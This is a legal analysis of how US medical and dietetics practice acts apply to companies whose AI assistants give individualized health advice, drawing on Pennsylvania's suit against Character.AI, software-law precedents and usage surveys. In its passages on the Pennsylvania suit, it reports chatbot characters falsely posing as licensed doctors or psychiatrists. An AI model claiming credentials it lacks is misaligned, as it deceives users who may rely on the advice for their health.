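# Occupational licensing law and AI systems that give individualized health advice

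## How health licensing works and where AI assistants meet it

Occupational licensing laws forbid people to do certain work without the state's permission. In the United States, they cover most health professions, including medicine, pharmacy and, in many states, dietetics (the planning of diets for health). A state licenses a profession through a practice act, a statute that defines the profession, requires a license for it and creates a board to enforce the requirement. Every state and territory has a practice act for medicine, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB).

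Legislatures wrote most of these acts with human practitioners in mind. AI assistants, meaning systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer users in conversation, now take questions that people once brought to a doctor, dietitian or pharmacist. These systems have not met the education and examination requirements that apply to human practitioners. The legal questions are whether a company that offers an assistant is practicing a profession unlawfully and, if so, whether the Constitution lets a state punish the company for the words its assistant produces.

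### The parts of a practice act

Practice acts differ from state to state, but most follow a common plan. FSMB's *Guidelines for the Structure and Function* sets out that plan for medicine, as a model for legislatures dating from 1956. The 2021 revision is not binding, and the federation did not expect any state to accept every part of it.

The rest of licensing law depends on how the profession is defined. In the model, a person practices medicine by offering or undertaking to prevent, diagnose or treat any disease, pain or abnormal condition of another person, by any means. Prescribing or giving drugs counts, as does offering surgery. So does advertising oneself as authorized to practice, or using "Dr." or "M.D." in work that concerns human disease, unless the title also names another healing profession in which the person holds a license. Because offering is enough, someone who proposes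 to diagnose a stranger has already practiced medicine, even if no diagnosis follows. The model also places the practice where the patient is, so a doctor in Ohio who treats a patient in Texas by video needs permission from Texas.

Nobody may do any of the defined acts without a license from the board, which grants one only after checking the applicant's schooling, examination results and past record.

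Exemptions exclude people whom the definition would otherwise cover. The model has eight, which cover medical students in training, unpaid helpers in an emergency, military doctors, religious healers, and nurses, dentists and psychologists who follow the law of their own profession. Another covers anyone who gives a household remedy to a family member. The definition is so wide that, without this exemption, a mother who gave her son honey for a cough would arguably be practicing medicine.

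Medical boards enforce these rules. The states and territories have 71 of them, because some states keep a separate board for osteopathic physicians. Under the model, a board investigates complaints, subpoenas records, holds hearings and decides cases on a preponderance of the evidence, which means a charge must be more likely true than not. Much of the board's leverage comes from its power to restrict, suspend or revoke a license. It has no such leverage over someone who never had a license, so it must go to court for an order, seek penalties, or refer the case to a prosecutor. Real boards are often weaker than the model, and in a few states the board only advises another agency.

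A single statute, Florida Statutes' *Unlicensed practice of a health care profession* (2024), covers the health professions that Florida's health department oversees. The department needs only probable cause to send a cease-and-desist notice, and the recipient has no right to an administrative hearing over the notice itself. The department may add a citation with a fine of $500 to $5,000 per incident, which becomes final unless the recipient disputes it within 30 days. Each day of practice after the notice is a separate violation, so a month of continued practice could bring fines of up to $150,000. The department can also ask a court for civil penalties or an order to stop (an injunction). Unlicensed practice is a felony even if no one is injured, with a minimum of one year's imprisonment, and a more serious felony if it results in serious bodily injury. The ban applies "regardless of the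 means" by which someone delivers the service.

### Acts, titles and claims

A practice act can restrict what people do, what they call themselves, or what they lead the public to believe. One statute often contains all three kinds of restriction, but they work differently.

A practice restriction allows only licensees to perform certain acts, regardless of the title a person uses. Suppose a woman with no license examines her neighbor's rash, tells him it is shingles and sells him a course of tablets. She has broken the rule even if she first told him she was not a doctor.

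Title protection laws restrict only who may use a professional title. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) describes a recent example from Oregon, where nonhuman entities, including AI systems, may not use the title of nurse. This rule does not stop an AI assistant from explaining how to dress a wound, as long as the assistant does not use the title.

Holding out means presenting oneself to the public as licensed or as a member of the profession. A person can do this by using a protected title, inventing a license number, or falsely claiming medical training. Under Florida law, someone who advertises that they can treat diabetes has offered to practice medicine, even if no patient responds.

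Pennsylvania's medical practice act combines these rules. The law firm Cooley counts four kinds of violation in it: practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, using a title to claim authority to practice, and claiming that authority in any other way. In May 2026, the state's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform for user-made chatbots, alleging false claims of the kind the act prohibits.

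A software company can usually satisfy a rule about titles and claims by changing its product's name and what the product tells users about itself. *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, an essay from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's health law center, points out that companies already have strong reasons to remove false credentials. The harder cases would then fall under the practice restriction, where a disclaimer may matter little and a court has to look at what the assistant did.

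### General information and individualized advice

Much of that inquiry concerns the difference between general information and individualized advice. General information is meant for the public, such as a leaflet on high blood pressure that tells every reader to eat less salt. Individualized advice is tailored to the facts one person has given, as when a dietitian reads a patient's blood tests, asks what she eats and sets her a daily limit for sodium. Cooley's lawyers expect regulators to draw a similar line for chatbots, treating one that gives generic tips on managing stress differently from one that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment.

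An observer can usually tell that a human practitioner is treating someone from signs such as an appointment, a fee or a clinic. The Petrie-Flom essay points out that chatbots offer few such signs, since people use the same screen and flat subscription for homework, entertainment and help with distress. That leaves only the conversation to judge by, and it can shift from general to personal partway through. A user may start with a general question about migraines and, three messages later, have given her age, her other illnesses and the name of the pill she took this morning. Unlike a medical encyclopedia, the chatbot can adapt its answers to these details.

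### Where free speech comes in

Advice consists of words, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. How closely a court examines a law depends on what the law regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023), a briefing for lawmakers, defines a content-based law as one that applies to speech because of its subject, topic or viewpoint. A town's sign law was content-based because it limited "political" signs more tightly than "ideological" ones. A city's restriction on signs for businesses located elsewhere was not, because it depended on where the sign stood. A viewpoint-based law is a content-based law that favors one side, such as a state law that let advisers praise a diet but not criticize it. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is the least restrictive means of advancing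 a compelling interest. The government rarely succeeds. Intermediate scrutiny, which generally applies to content-neutral laws and to advertising, requires a substantial interest and a law drawn narrowly to serve it. Rational-basis review requires only a reasonable ground for the law, and nearly all laws survive it.

Licensing fits most naturally at that lowest level of scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), a law that mainly restricts conduct may raise no First Amendment issue, even if it incidentally burdens some speech. A surgeon's license is an easy case because the state is regulating the operation, and the talk beforehand is incidental to it. When the whole service is talk, the state will call the advice treatment, which is conduct, while the adviser will call it speech. Which description a court accepts can determine the level of scrutiny.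 The Supreme Court took up that dispute in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a Colorado counselor's talk therapy.

### What people ask assistants

Roughly a third of American adults now ask AI assistants health questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health policy research group, put the share at 32% over the previous year. West Health (2026), which surveyed adults with Gallup in late 2025, found that the share was one in four, or more than 66 million people. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the differences between these figures are poor evidence of growth.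 Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, cite better evidence from a question Pew repeated, in which the share of adults who had ever used a chatbot for any purpose rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%.

The kind of question people ask matters more for licensing law than the number of people asking. In the Pew survey, 25% of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. People who want to know the cause of their symptoms have to describe them, so about a quarter of adults have at least invited individualized advice. Most seem satisfied, since only 5% of the people who use chatbots for health called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. But that figure measures satisfaction, and users may be unable to notice an error.

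Some people turn to AI for health advice because they can't easily see a professional. Medical Economics (2026) reported that 38% of users under 30 cited not having a regular physician or not being able to get an appointment as a major reason for using AI. Speed was a more common reason, with 65% of users wanting quick or immediate information.

AI health products have meanwhile become more individualized. On January 7, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their hospital records, Apple Health data and diet apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) gives examples of its use, such as summarizing recent blood tests before an appointment or advising on diet and exercise. OpenAI opened the product to a small group at first and described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

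On July 23, OpenAI widened the release to adults across the United States, including those on the free plan. Early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. The assistant can therefore now draw on a user's medications, lab results and recent visits in any conversation, if the user permits it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* described the aim as a shift from general questions and answers to a more personalized companion. OpenAI still tells users that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional's judgment.

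OpenAI reports that the number of people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week grew from 230 million in January to more than 300 million in July. The January figure is explicitly worldwide. OpenAI defines health questions broadly, including preparing for an appointment and building a healthier routine, and people don't need a license to help with either.

### Three test requests

Three requests illustrate the legal questions. Each falls within the field of a different profession, and in each the user writes to a general-purpose assistant that has not claimed to hold a license.

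In the first example, which falls under medicine, a man writes that he feels dizzy and short of breath, and asks what he has and what he should do. An assistant could list the common causes, from dehydration to a blood clot in the lung. It could also ask his age and what medicines he takes, name the most likely cause, and tell him either to call an ambulance or to rest and wait.

A woman with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease, a moderate loss of kidney function, asks an AI assistant for a week's meal plan. Her two conditions can require conflicting diets, since beans and whole grains help to steady blood sugar but contain potassium and phosphorus, which damaged kidneys may fail to clear. The assistant might give her a sample menu like those a hospital prints for all such patients, or it might plan seven days of meals with portions based on her weight and latest blood tests. A dietitian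 would ordinarily prepare the individualized plan.

The third is a question for a pharmacist. A man on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether he may take ibuprofen and what to do about a missed dose. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, and the leaflet that comes with the drug covers both questions in general terms. An assistant with access to his records could use his last clotting test to tell him how much warfarin to take tonight.

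## What medical practice acts forbid and whether a software maker can violate them

The dizzy man's question falls under medicine, so whether an assistant may lawfully tell him what he has depends first on the wording of his state's medical practice act. Pennsylvania's and California's acts are broad, and Texas's is narrower. The three statutes differ on what counts as practicing medicine, whether it must be done for a fee, and whether a company can be a "person" who does it.

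### The forbidden acts

Pennsylvania's medical practice act says that no one may practice medicine and surgery, or "attempt to offer to practice" them, without a license (63 P.S. § 422.38). The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened the suit against Character.AI's owner, relies on that section. The act defines medicine and surgery by their aims, which Cooley's lawyers quote as "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man," a definition that, taken literally, would include a running coach's work.

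The definition does not mention diagnosis, but a Pennsylvania court read an earlier act, from 1911, to include it. Syfert reproduces the decision, which concerned spinal manipulation. The court held that medicine and surgery together included finding the cause of physical and mental ills, and it dismissed an alternative description of the treatment as "an ingenious play on words." A company that labeled its assistant's diagnoses "wellness insights" would face the same objection.

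California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, as republished on the website Public.Law, applies to any unlicensed person who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for any ailment" or other physical or mental condition. It makes these acts crimes, along with advertising a system of treating the sick without a license. The fine can reach $10,000, and an individual can go to jail or prison.

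Diagnosis is the clearest example of these acts that an assistant can perform with words alone. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038* defines it as "any undertaking by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to find out whether a person has a physical or mental disorder. The definition includes using machines to make a diagnosis and tell the person the conclusion. Taking someone's blood pressure counts, but using machines to measure height or weight does not. The California Attorney General traces the wording to a 1951 statute. Before then, California courts had described diagnosis more simply as recognizing a disease from its symptoms. The phrase "any method" is broad enough to include software, though legislators in 1951 presumably had physical machines in mind.

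Section 2054 of the same code makes it a misdemeanor to use words such as "doctor" or "M.D." in an advertisement, or on a sign, business card or letterhead, to suggest falsely that one is a licensed physician. A company that obeys section 2054 can still violate section 2052.

Texas law also covers diagnosis and treatment "by any system or method," but, in the text on FindLaw, only if the person "publicly professes to be a physician or surgeon" or directly or indirectly charges for the service. Someone who tells a neighbor, free of charge, that her rash is shingles has diagnosed a disease under California's definition, but has not practiced medicine under Texas's unless that person also publicly claims to be a physician or surgeon.

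### Payment, intent and injury

Many AI assistants are free, so it matters whether a state's law depends on payment. California's definition of diagnosis applies "whether gratuitous or not," and Pennsylvania's prohibition does not mention money. In Texas, where payment can matter, a company could argue that it did not charge users of its free plan.

Paid plans are harder to classify. Character.AI's plan costs $9.99 a month and mainly gives subscribers faster access. The company could argue that this flat fee is not a charge for diagnosis, since subscribers pay the same whether or not they mention their health. Texas could answer that the word "indirectly" is meant to cover fees charged for something else.

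Neither section 2052 nor Pennsylvania's section 422.38 expressly requires that the offender intend harm or know that the act requires a license. Criminal courts usually ask whether the defendant meant to do the forbidden act, and a company would say that it never meant to diagnose anyone. In California, according to the defense firm Shouse Law, unlicensed practice is a crime even if no one is hurt, and a patient's recovery is no defense. A company therefore could not defend itself by showing that its assistant's diagnoses were accurate, even if they were better than most doctors'.

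Pennsylvania's board can ask a court for an injunction without a criminal conviction, and under the statute "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured." The board could therefore sue Character Technologies based on one investigator's conversation with a chatbot. If the court finds unlawful practice, it "shall enjoin" the offender until he has a license. A private plaintiff seeking an injunction would ordinarily have to show a harm that money could not repair.

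### Exemptions

The exemptions offer software makers little protection. The National Athletic Trainers' Association's partial copy of the Pennsylvania act, *PA Athletic Training Code (Certification)*, lists sections on medical students, consultation, federal medical staff, other licensed practitioners and technicians to whom a doctor delegates work. All of these sections concern human beings. California exempts emergency help and "the domestic administration of family remedies," which protects a parent more readily than a company.

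In 2002, the California legislature created a wider exemption to allow for alternative medicine. Under sections 2053.5 and 2053.6, an unlicensed person may treat clients after telling them in writing that he or she is not a licensed physician, describing his or her training, and getting a written acknowledgment. The exemption does not protect anyone who prescribes drugs, recommends stopping a prescribed drug, or willfully diagnoses and treats a condition in a way that risks serious harm. A company could put the disclosure on a sign-up screen, but it would struggle to describe a language model's training in the sense the legislature meant. The exclusion for serious harm might also apply to advice about shortness of breath, since a wrong answer can be fatal.

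Texas has an exemption that fits assistants better. Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 151.054* says that the state's rules on physicians do not prohibit "the dissemination of information relating to self-care" or stop a person from seeking or providing advice "relating to that person's self-care." The second clause plainly lets the dizzy man ask for advice, but it is less clear whether it protects whoever answers him, because "that person" seems to refer to someone dealing with his own care. "Dissemination" suggests a message sent to many people, so it describes a web page more naturally than a private reply. The section also says that it does not authorize anyone to practice medicine.

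### Who the practitioner would be

A language model is neither a human being nor a legal entity, so it cannot hold a license, pay a fine or obey an injunction. Even in Delaware, which now forbids nonhuman entities from practicing medicine, someone else would have to be held responsible for a violation, most obviously the company that runs the model.

Whether a company can commit the offense depends partly on whether the word "person" includes corporations. Under Pennsylvania's general rules for reading statutes, it does unless the context clearly indicates otherwise. California's medical chapter also counts corporations as persons, although it allows only natural persons to hold licenses. A company could object that Pennsylvania's injunction section, which provides for stopping "him" until "he has been duly licensed," is written for a human being who could earn a license. The reply is that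 this reading would let corporations do what the act forbids every unlicensed individual to do.

Texas resolves the ambiguity in companies' favor, at least for the basic offense. There, "person" means an individual unless a provision expressly includes partnerships, associations or corporations, and the definition of practicing medicine does not mention them. Section 165.156 of the Texas Occupations Code, however, expressly forbids corporations to indicate that they are entitled to practice medicine when they are not. A software company in Texas therefore runs a greater risk from indicating that it may practice medicine than from the answers its product gives.

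Many states also ban the corporate practice of medicine, meaning that businesses owned by non-physicians may not practice through doctors they employ. The usual justification is that an employer with sales targets might interfere with a doctor's judgment. Under California's code, corporations have "no professional rights, privileges, or powers." EG Attorneys' *Practicing Medicine Without a License in California* gives the example of an entrepreneur who buys a medical practice and hires its former owner to run it. The entrepreneur violates section 2052 even though only the licensed doctor treats patients.

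This doctrine helps a state show that a business can practice medicine unlawfully. A company that may not practice through a licensed doctor will have trouble claiming that it may practice through a program. But the doctrine does not establish that running a program is practicing medicine. In the clinic example, somebody is indisputably practicing medicine, and the only dispute is over who may own the business.

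Pennsylvania's petition alleges that Character Technologies practiced medicine "through the use of its artificial intelligence system." The Petrie-Flom Center essay describes this as treating the chatbot as the means by which a corporation practices. Similarly, in criminal law, someone who commits a crime through a tool or an unwitting helper has committed it personally. Elsewhere, the petition accuses the company of "allowing" a character to pose as a doctor. That theory is weaker because it faults the company for permitting the conduct rather than for practicing medicine itself.

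The weaker theory may matter on Character.AI because users write the characters. As McDermott points out in *Character flaw* (2026), the company may have enabled the false claims through its platform's design without writing them. A user who describes a character as a psychiatrist supplies that title, but doesn't write what the character later tells a stranger and may have intended it as fiction. A general-purpose assistant like the one in the test request has no third party writing its character, so the only parties are the company and the man asking the question.

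Section 2052 also punishes anyone who "conspires with or aids or abets another" to commit the offense, but another person has to commit it. If the model is not a person, the company has nobody to abet. Aiding and abetting liability could apply to a platform whose human users practice medicine on it, although an aider must ordinarily know of the other person's unlawful purpose and intend to help.

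A company might instead put a licensed doctor in charge. If the doctor reads each exchange and approves each answer, the doctor is practicing medicine with the help of a tool, and the remaining dispute is over the corporate practice of medicine. The company has much weaker legal protection if the doctor approves the system once and never sees the patients' messages. Pennsylvania lets doctors delegate some tasks to practitioners and technicians, but software is neither. In California, a doctor who aids an unlicensed person's practice commits professional misconduct and can lose his or her license.

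The patient's location generally determines which state's law applies, so moving the servers would not help a company avoid a state's law. EG Attorneys lists telemedicine from another state as an example of unlicensed practice in California, and Texas has a similar rule. Character Technologies has its headquarters in California, but the investigator who opened the account was in Harrisburg. A company with users nationwide therefore has to comply with every state's definition of medical practice. According to Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026), Pennsylvania's theory could work in any state with a similarly broad prohibition.

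### What courts decided about legal software

The closest precedents come from the practice of law, which also requires a license. Three American courts have considered whether a company practiced law by selling software that prepared documents for customers.

The first of these cases was in Texas. Parsons Technology sold *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that questioned users and adapted wills, agreements and other legal forms to their answers. According to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the committee that sued the company consisted of six lawyers and three laypeople. Parsons argued that practicing law required personal contact with a client. In January 1999, a federal district court rejected that argument and banned the sale of the program in Texas. According to Casebriefs, the court held that even advising someone whether to file a form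 is the practice of law, because it requires legal skill and knowledge.

The court treated selling the program as the act of practice. This is the broadest theory in the three cases and would easily cover a language model, since an assistant asks more questions than *Quicken Family Lawyer* did and adapts its answers more closely. The ruling lasted five months. The legislature changed the definition of law practice to exclude software that "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and the Fifth Circuit then lifted the ban in *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999).

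The legislature heard arguments that apply equally well to health assistants. *HB 1507* (1999), the House Research Organization's briefing on the bill, reports supporters' claims that self-help programs were cheap and had drawn no documented consumer complaints. Opponents objected to "cyber lawyers," onscreen figures that gave opinions on the facts a user supplied. They wanted these figures to meet the same licensing requirements as human lawyers, and said people harmed by a program lacked the remedies available to a bad lawyer's clients.

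Texas never passed an equivalent exemption for medical software. A state could argue that legislators know how to exempt software and chose not to do so for medicine. A company could reply that the Texas medical act already protects information about self-care, so it needed no amendment.

The Ninth Circuit's *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (2007) is a more useful precedent because it applied California law and no legislature has overturned its reasoning on personalized advice. Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. He typed in his debts, income and property. The software placed each item in the papers and selected which belongings to claim as exempt from creditors. It also inserted a statement that he had done the work himself "without any human intervention other than mine."

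The court held that the company had prepared the papers, reasoning that customers always have to supply their own facts and that a preparer need not meet them in person. This weakens the argument that someone who consults software is merely helping himself. On the separate charge of practicing law, the court relied on a combination of features: the site had advertised an "expert system" that knew the law, promised service comparable to a top bankruptcy lawyer's, and given customers "personalized — albeit automated — counsel."

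An assistant that considers a man's age and medicines before telling him what is wrong also gives personalized advice, but it may lack the bankruptcy site's claims of expertise. OpenAI tells users that its health product does not replace a professional's judgment, which is nearly the opposite of what the site promised. The judges did not say whether personalized guidance would have been enough without the claims of expertise, and they declined to decide "whether software alone, or other types of programs," would constitute the practice of law.

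The third case concerned LegalZoom, which sold wills and company papers online. In *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc.* (2011), the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri distinguished the company's blank forms, which anyone could download and complete, from its questionnaire service. The questionnaire software skipped questions that did not apply to a customer and removed unneeded clauses. For example, a customer with no children received a will with no gifts to children. Employees checked the answers for errors and inconsistencies, then formatted, printed and mailed the document.

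The court found this service much like a lawyer's interview with a client. It refused to dismiss most of the customers' claims, but it stressed that "the role played by its human employees" made the service more than self-help, not its delivery online. It also held that a computer could not prepare the document unless a human had programmed it with rules from Missouri law.

Those reasons fit a language model poorly. No employee reads the dizzy man's message before the reply appears, and no programmer wrote a rule linking his symptoms to a blood clot. The model's answers come from patterns it learned in training. Human decisions still shape those answers, because the maker chooses the training material, rewards some kinds of answer over others and writes standing instructions. But these decisions determine each answer less directly than LegalZoom's template determined its documents. LegalZoom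 sent identical documents to all Missouri customers who gave the same information, while an assistant may word its answer differently each time.

Other authorities put less weight on the employees. The Supreme Court of Ohio's board on unauthorized practice concluded that a service gives legal advice whenever it selects a form or its clauses based on a customer's answers, even online. That reasoning would cover a fully automated service. Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis*, a commentary on the Missouri order, found the court's reasoning unpersuasive, including its distinction between a printed kit and an online service. According to ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*, the parties to the Missouri case reached a deal just before trial that let LegalZoom stay in the state if it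 changed parts of its business.

None of the three cases binds a court that is interpreting a medical statute. Judges also have more freedom to define the practice of law, which Missouri's courts regard as their role, while a court in a medical case would have to follow the legislature's definition. In California that should help the state, since section 2038 covers any method of diagnosis and expressly mentions machines. The court in *Reynoso* had no comparable text and still found against the software company.

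### Books, symptom lists and tailored answers

Home medical guides have long told readers what dizziness might mean, and publishers do not need a medical license to sell them. Cases on practicing law without a license suggest why. In 1978, Missouri's highest court allowed a company to sell do-it-yourself divorce kits with forms and instructions, as long as it gave buyers no personal advice. The court relied on a Florida decision that allowed Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service, to sell forms and general printed information but not to tell customers which remedies they had or correct their mistakes. Adams Drafting describes the general rule as a ban on advice aimed at the problems of "a designated or readily identifiable person."

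Courts have not always exempted books from licensing laws. In 1992, a Texas appeals court held in *Fadia* that a nonlawyer had practiced law by writing a manual on wills. He had given up his free-speech argument, so the court did not consider it.

The reader of a medical book has to match the general rule to his own case. The book may tell him that dehydration, anemia and a clot in the lung can all make a person dizzy and breathless, but he has to decide which description fits. The Missouri court emphasized that buyers of the divorce kit had to choose the provisions they needed, whereas LegalZoom chose for its customers. An assistant that asks follow-up questions and picks the most likely cause also does the matching for the user.

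The distinction between general information and individualized advice can be thin in practice. A web page might say that people over 65 who take blood thinners should see a doctor promptly about new dizziness. An assistant might tell a 67-year-old man on warfarin to see a doctor promptly about his new dizziness. Both give him the same information, but the law scrutinizes the second more closely because he is more likely to rely on it as a judgment about his own body, and because he cannot see which facts the software left out.

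How a company supplies its software also matters. A home blood-pressure monitor gives a personal result, but its owner takes the reading himself after the manufacturer has sold the device. An AI assistant usually runs on its maker's computers, which produce each answer on request. That makes it more like LegalZoom's service than the divorce kit. A developer that publishes a model for people to download and run at home can argue more strongly that its product is like the kit.

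### The man who is dizzy and short of breath

If the assistant lists the common causes and tells the man to call an ambulance if he has chest pain or faints, it has done little more than a first-aid manual does. Texas expressly allows people to share that kind of information. Even California's broad definition of diagnosis requires an attempt to find out whether a particular person has a disorder.

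The fuller answer carries more legal risk. Suppose the assistant learns that the user is 34, takes no medicines and spent the afternoon working in the sun. It then tells him that he is probably dehydrated and should drink water, rest and wait.

California could argue that this is diagnosis in the ordinary sense as well as the statutory one. The man described his symptoms, and the assistant asked for more facts, excluded some causes and told him its conclusion. The company chose to offer this system and runs the computers behind it. Under section 2038, it does not matter that the answer was free or that a machine produced it. A disclaimer elsewhere on the screen does not change what the man asked for and received. If he had paid an unlicensed person to have the same conversation by telephone, few courts would hesitate to call it unlicensed practice.

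The company could reply that it never undertook to find out anything about this man. It built a tool for general use, and he chose to use it on himself, much as he might have taken his own blood pressure. Read literally, section 2052 would also make it a crime to tell a coworker that he seems to have the flu, so courts have to limit it somehow. They could reasonably confine it to people who present themselves as healers or who take charge of a patient's care. Courts also usually resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Boards had years to act against online symptom checkers, yet Pennsylvania's appears to be the first to take an AI chatbot to court under a medical practice act. Its suit rests on false credentials.

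California has the stronger textual argument. The comparison with a blood-pressure monitor fails because section 2038 covers machines used to give a person "any conclusion regarding his or her physical or mental condition," and "you are probably dehydrated" is such a conclusion. The lenity argument is also weaker than it looks. When LegalZoom made it in Missouri, the court answered that the statute clearly covered LegalZoom's conduct. The software maker's best hope in California is that a judge will find the literal meaning too broad to accept.

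The case would be closer in Pennsylvania. The state's definition of medicine is at least as broad as California's, but it mentions neither machines nor diagnosis, so a court could more easily read it to require a human practitioner. In Texas, the company should win if it has not claimed to be a physician, because the state's definition of practicing medicine applies to individuals.

The advice at the end of the answer could also affect the result. Telling the man to call an ambulance sends him to someone with a license, and any bystander might give the same advice. Telling him to rest and wait depends on judging that his condition is not dangerous, and may lead him not to see a doctor at all.

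## How dietetics laws differ from state to state

Every state requires a license to practice medicine, but states differ on whether to require one for planning another person's diet. In Florida, if a doctor is treating a woman with diabetes and kidney disease, only a licensed professional may sell her a tailored meal plan, while in New York anyone may.

### Licenses, certificates and titles

Dietetics laws take three forms, according to *Consumer Protection Through Professional Regulation* (2018), a brief from the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the dietitians' professional association. Under licensure, the state issues licenses and may forbid unlicensed people to do the work. Certification reserves a title for practitioners who meet the state's standards, but anyone may do the work. Title protection alone reserves titles but sets no state standards of practice. A few states have no dietetics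 law.

The Commission on Dietetic Registration (2021), which credentials registered dietitians, published a state-by-state list that yields these totals:

| Kind of law | States | May an unlicensed person plan diets? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensure | 38 | In some of these states |
| Certification | 7 | Yes, but not under a certified title |
| Title protection only | 3 | Yes, but not under a protected title |
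| No dietetics law | 2 | Yes |

Newer lists agree on which states have no dietetics statute and which only protect titles. The Commission on Dietetic Registration's *State Licensure* still shows no statute in Arizona or Michigan. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *Licensure Map and Statutes by State* lists California, Colorado and Virginia as the states that only protect titles. Virginia, for example, reserves the words "dietitian" and "nutritionist," alone or after a word such as "licensed." The Academy's *Academy Urges U.S. Department of Education to Recognize Nutrition and Dietetics* (2026) puts the number of states that require licensure at 46, but the Commission's list reaches only 45 even with certification included.

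A license can protect a title without restricting the work. *Dietitians at a glance*, from the state regulator TDLR, classifies Texas's dietitian licensing law as a title act, not a practice act. Under that law, a Texan with no license may plan a kidney patient's meals and even call himself a dietitian, as long as he doesn't claim to be a "licensed" or "registered" one.

At least 19 states have passed laws that restrict the work itself. *CNS State-By-State Practice Rights* (2026) labels 16 of them "exclusive scope." It is the American Nutrition Association's guide for certified nutrition specialists, whose credential is separate from the dietitian's. The 16 include Georgia and Tennessee, which passed bills in 2026, and New Jersey, which is still writing its rules. The other three are Alabama and South Dakota, which don't let these specialists give any nutrition counseling, and South Carolina,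 whose code has an exclusivity clause linked from the Commission's list.

At least 17 states do not restrict who may give nutrition advice: the 12 without licensure, plus Alaska, Maine, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Texas. Maine licenses dietitians, but NANP's *State by State Licensing Requirements for Nutrition Professionals* (2024), a guide from a trade association for holistic nutritionists, lists it among the states without such a restriction.

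The other 14 states license dietitians, but these lists don't show whether an unlicensed person may do the same work there. Some of these states probably restrict it, since the Academy wrote in 2018 that most states reserved medical nutrition therapy and other nutrition services for qualified people.

### Medical nutrition therapy

Many of the restrictive states require a license only for medical nutrition therapy, which means assessing a patient's nutrition and planning a diet to treat a diagnosed disease. For the woman in the test request, a dietitian would start with her weight, her blood tests and what she eats now. If the blood tests showed that her potassium was too high, the dietitian would replace some of the beans and potatoes in her diet, then check her next blood test to see whether the change had worked.

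The Florida Senate bill *An act relating to the Dietetics and Nutrition Practice Act* (2026) lists the same steps: nutrition assessment, diagnosis, intervention and monitoring. Here, a "nutrition diagnosis" identifies a problem with nutrition and excludes a medical diagnosis. Under the bill, any one of these steps is medical nutrition therapy if its purpose is to manage or treat a disease or medical condition.

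Whether a menu counts as medical nutrition therapy can depend on its purpose. A low-salt diet is medical nutrition therapy when a dietitian plans it to treat a man's heart failure, but the same diet can be ordinary advice when a cooking coach gives it to someone healthy.

The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics explains that a state can restrict dietetics and nutrition services broadly or restrict only medical nutrition therapy. A broad law could stop a gym trainer from telling a client to eat more protein, so legislatures that choose one often add long lists of exemptions. A narrow law needs fewer exemptions and focuses on sick people, whom a bad diet can hurt sooner. In *Florida's New Licensure Law* (2020), the Academy says that medical nutrition therapy carries the most significant risk of harm. It also calls Florida's earlier, broader restriction "potentially-unconstitutional," which gives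 legislatures a legal reason to prefer a narrow law.

How much harm unlicensed advisers cause is disputed. The Colorado General Assembly's bill *Regulation of Medical Nutrition Therapy* (2025) would have required a license to provide the therapy starting in September 2026, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. According to The Journal's *Gov. Polis vetoes 11 bills, a personal record* (2025), Polis relied on a 2024 state review that found too little evidence of harm to justify regulating the whole profession. The Academy asserts in its 2018 brief that unqualified practitioners cause serious injuries and even deaths, but it gives no figures, and its members stand to gain from licensing. Still, the lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety, because a poor diet often does its damage slowly and few patients would trace it to one adviser.

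### Florida's Dietetics and Nutrition Practice Act

Florida's 1988 act uses broad definitions. *Heather Kokesch Del Castillo v. Secretary, Florida Department of Health* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's ruling on a health coach's free-speech challenge, quotes most of these definitions. "Dietetics and nutrition practice" includes assessing nutrition needs from appropriate data, recommending diets and nutrient intake, and "ordering therapeutic diets." "Nutrition counseling" means advising people on what to eat "by integrating information from the nutrition assessment." The definitions don't require the client to be ill, so they cover a meal plan for a healthy runner as well as one for a kidney patient.

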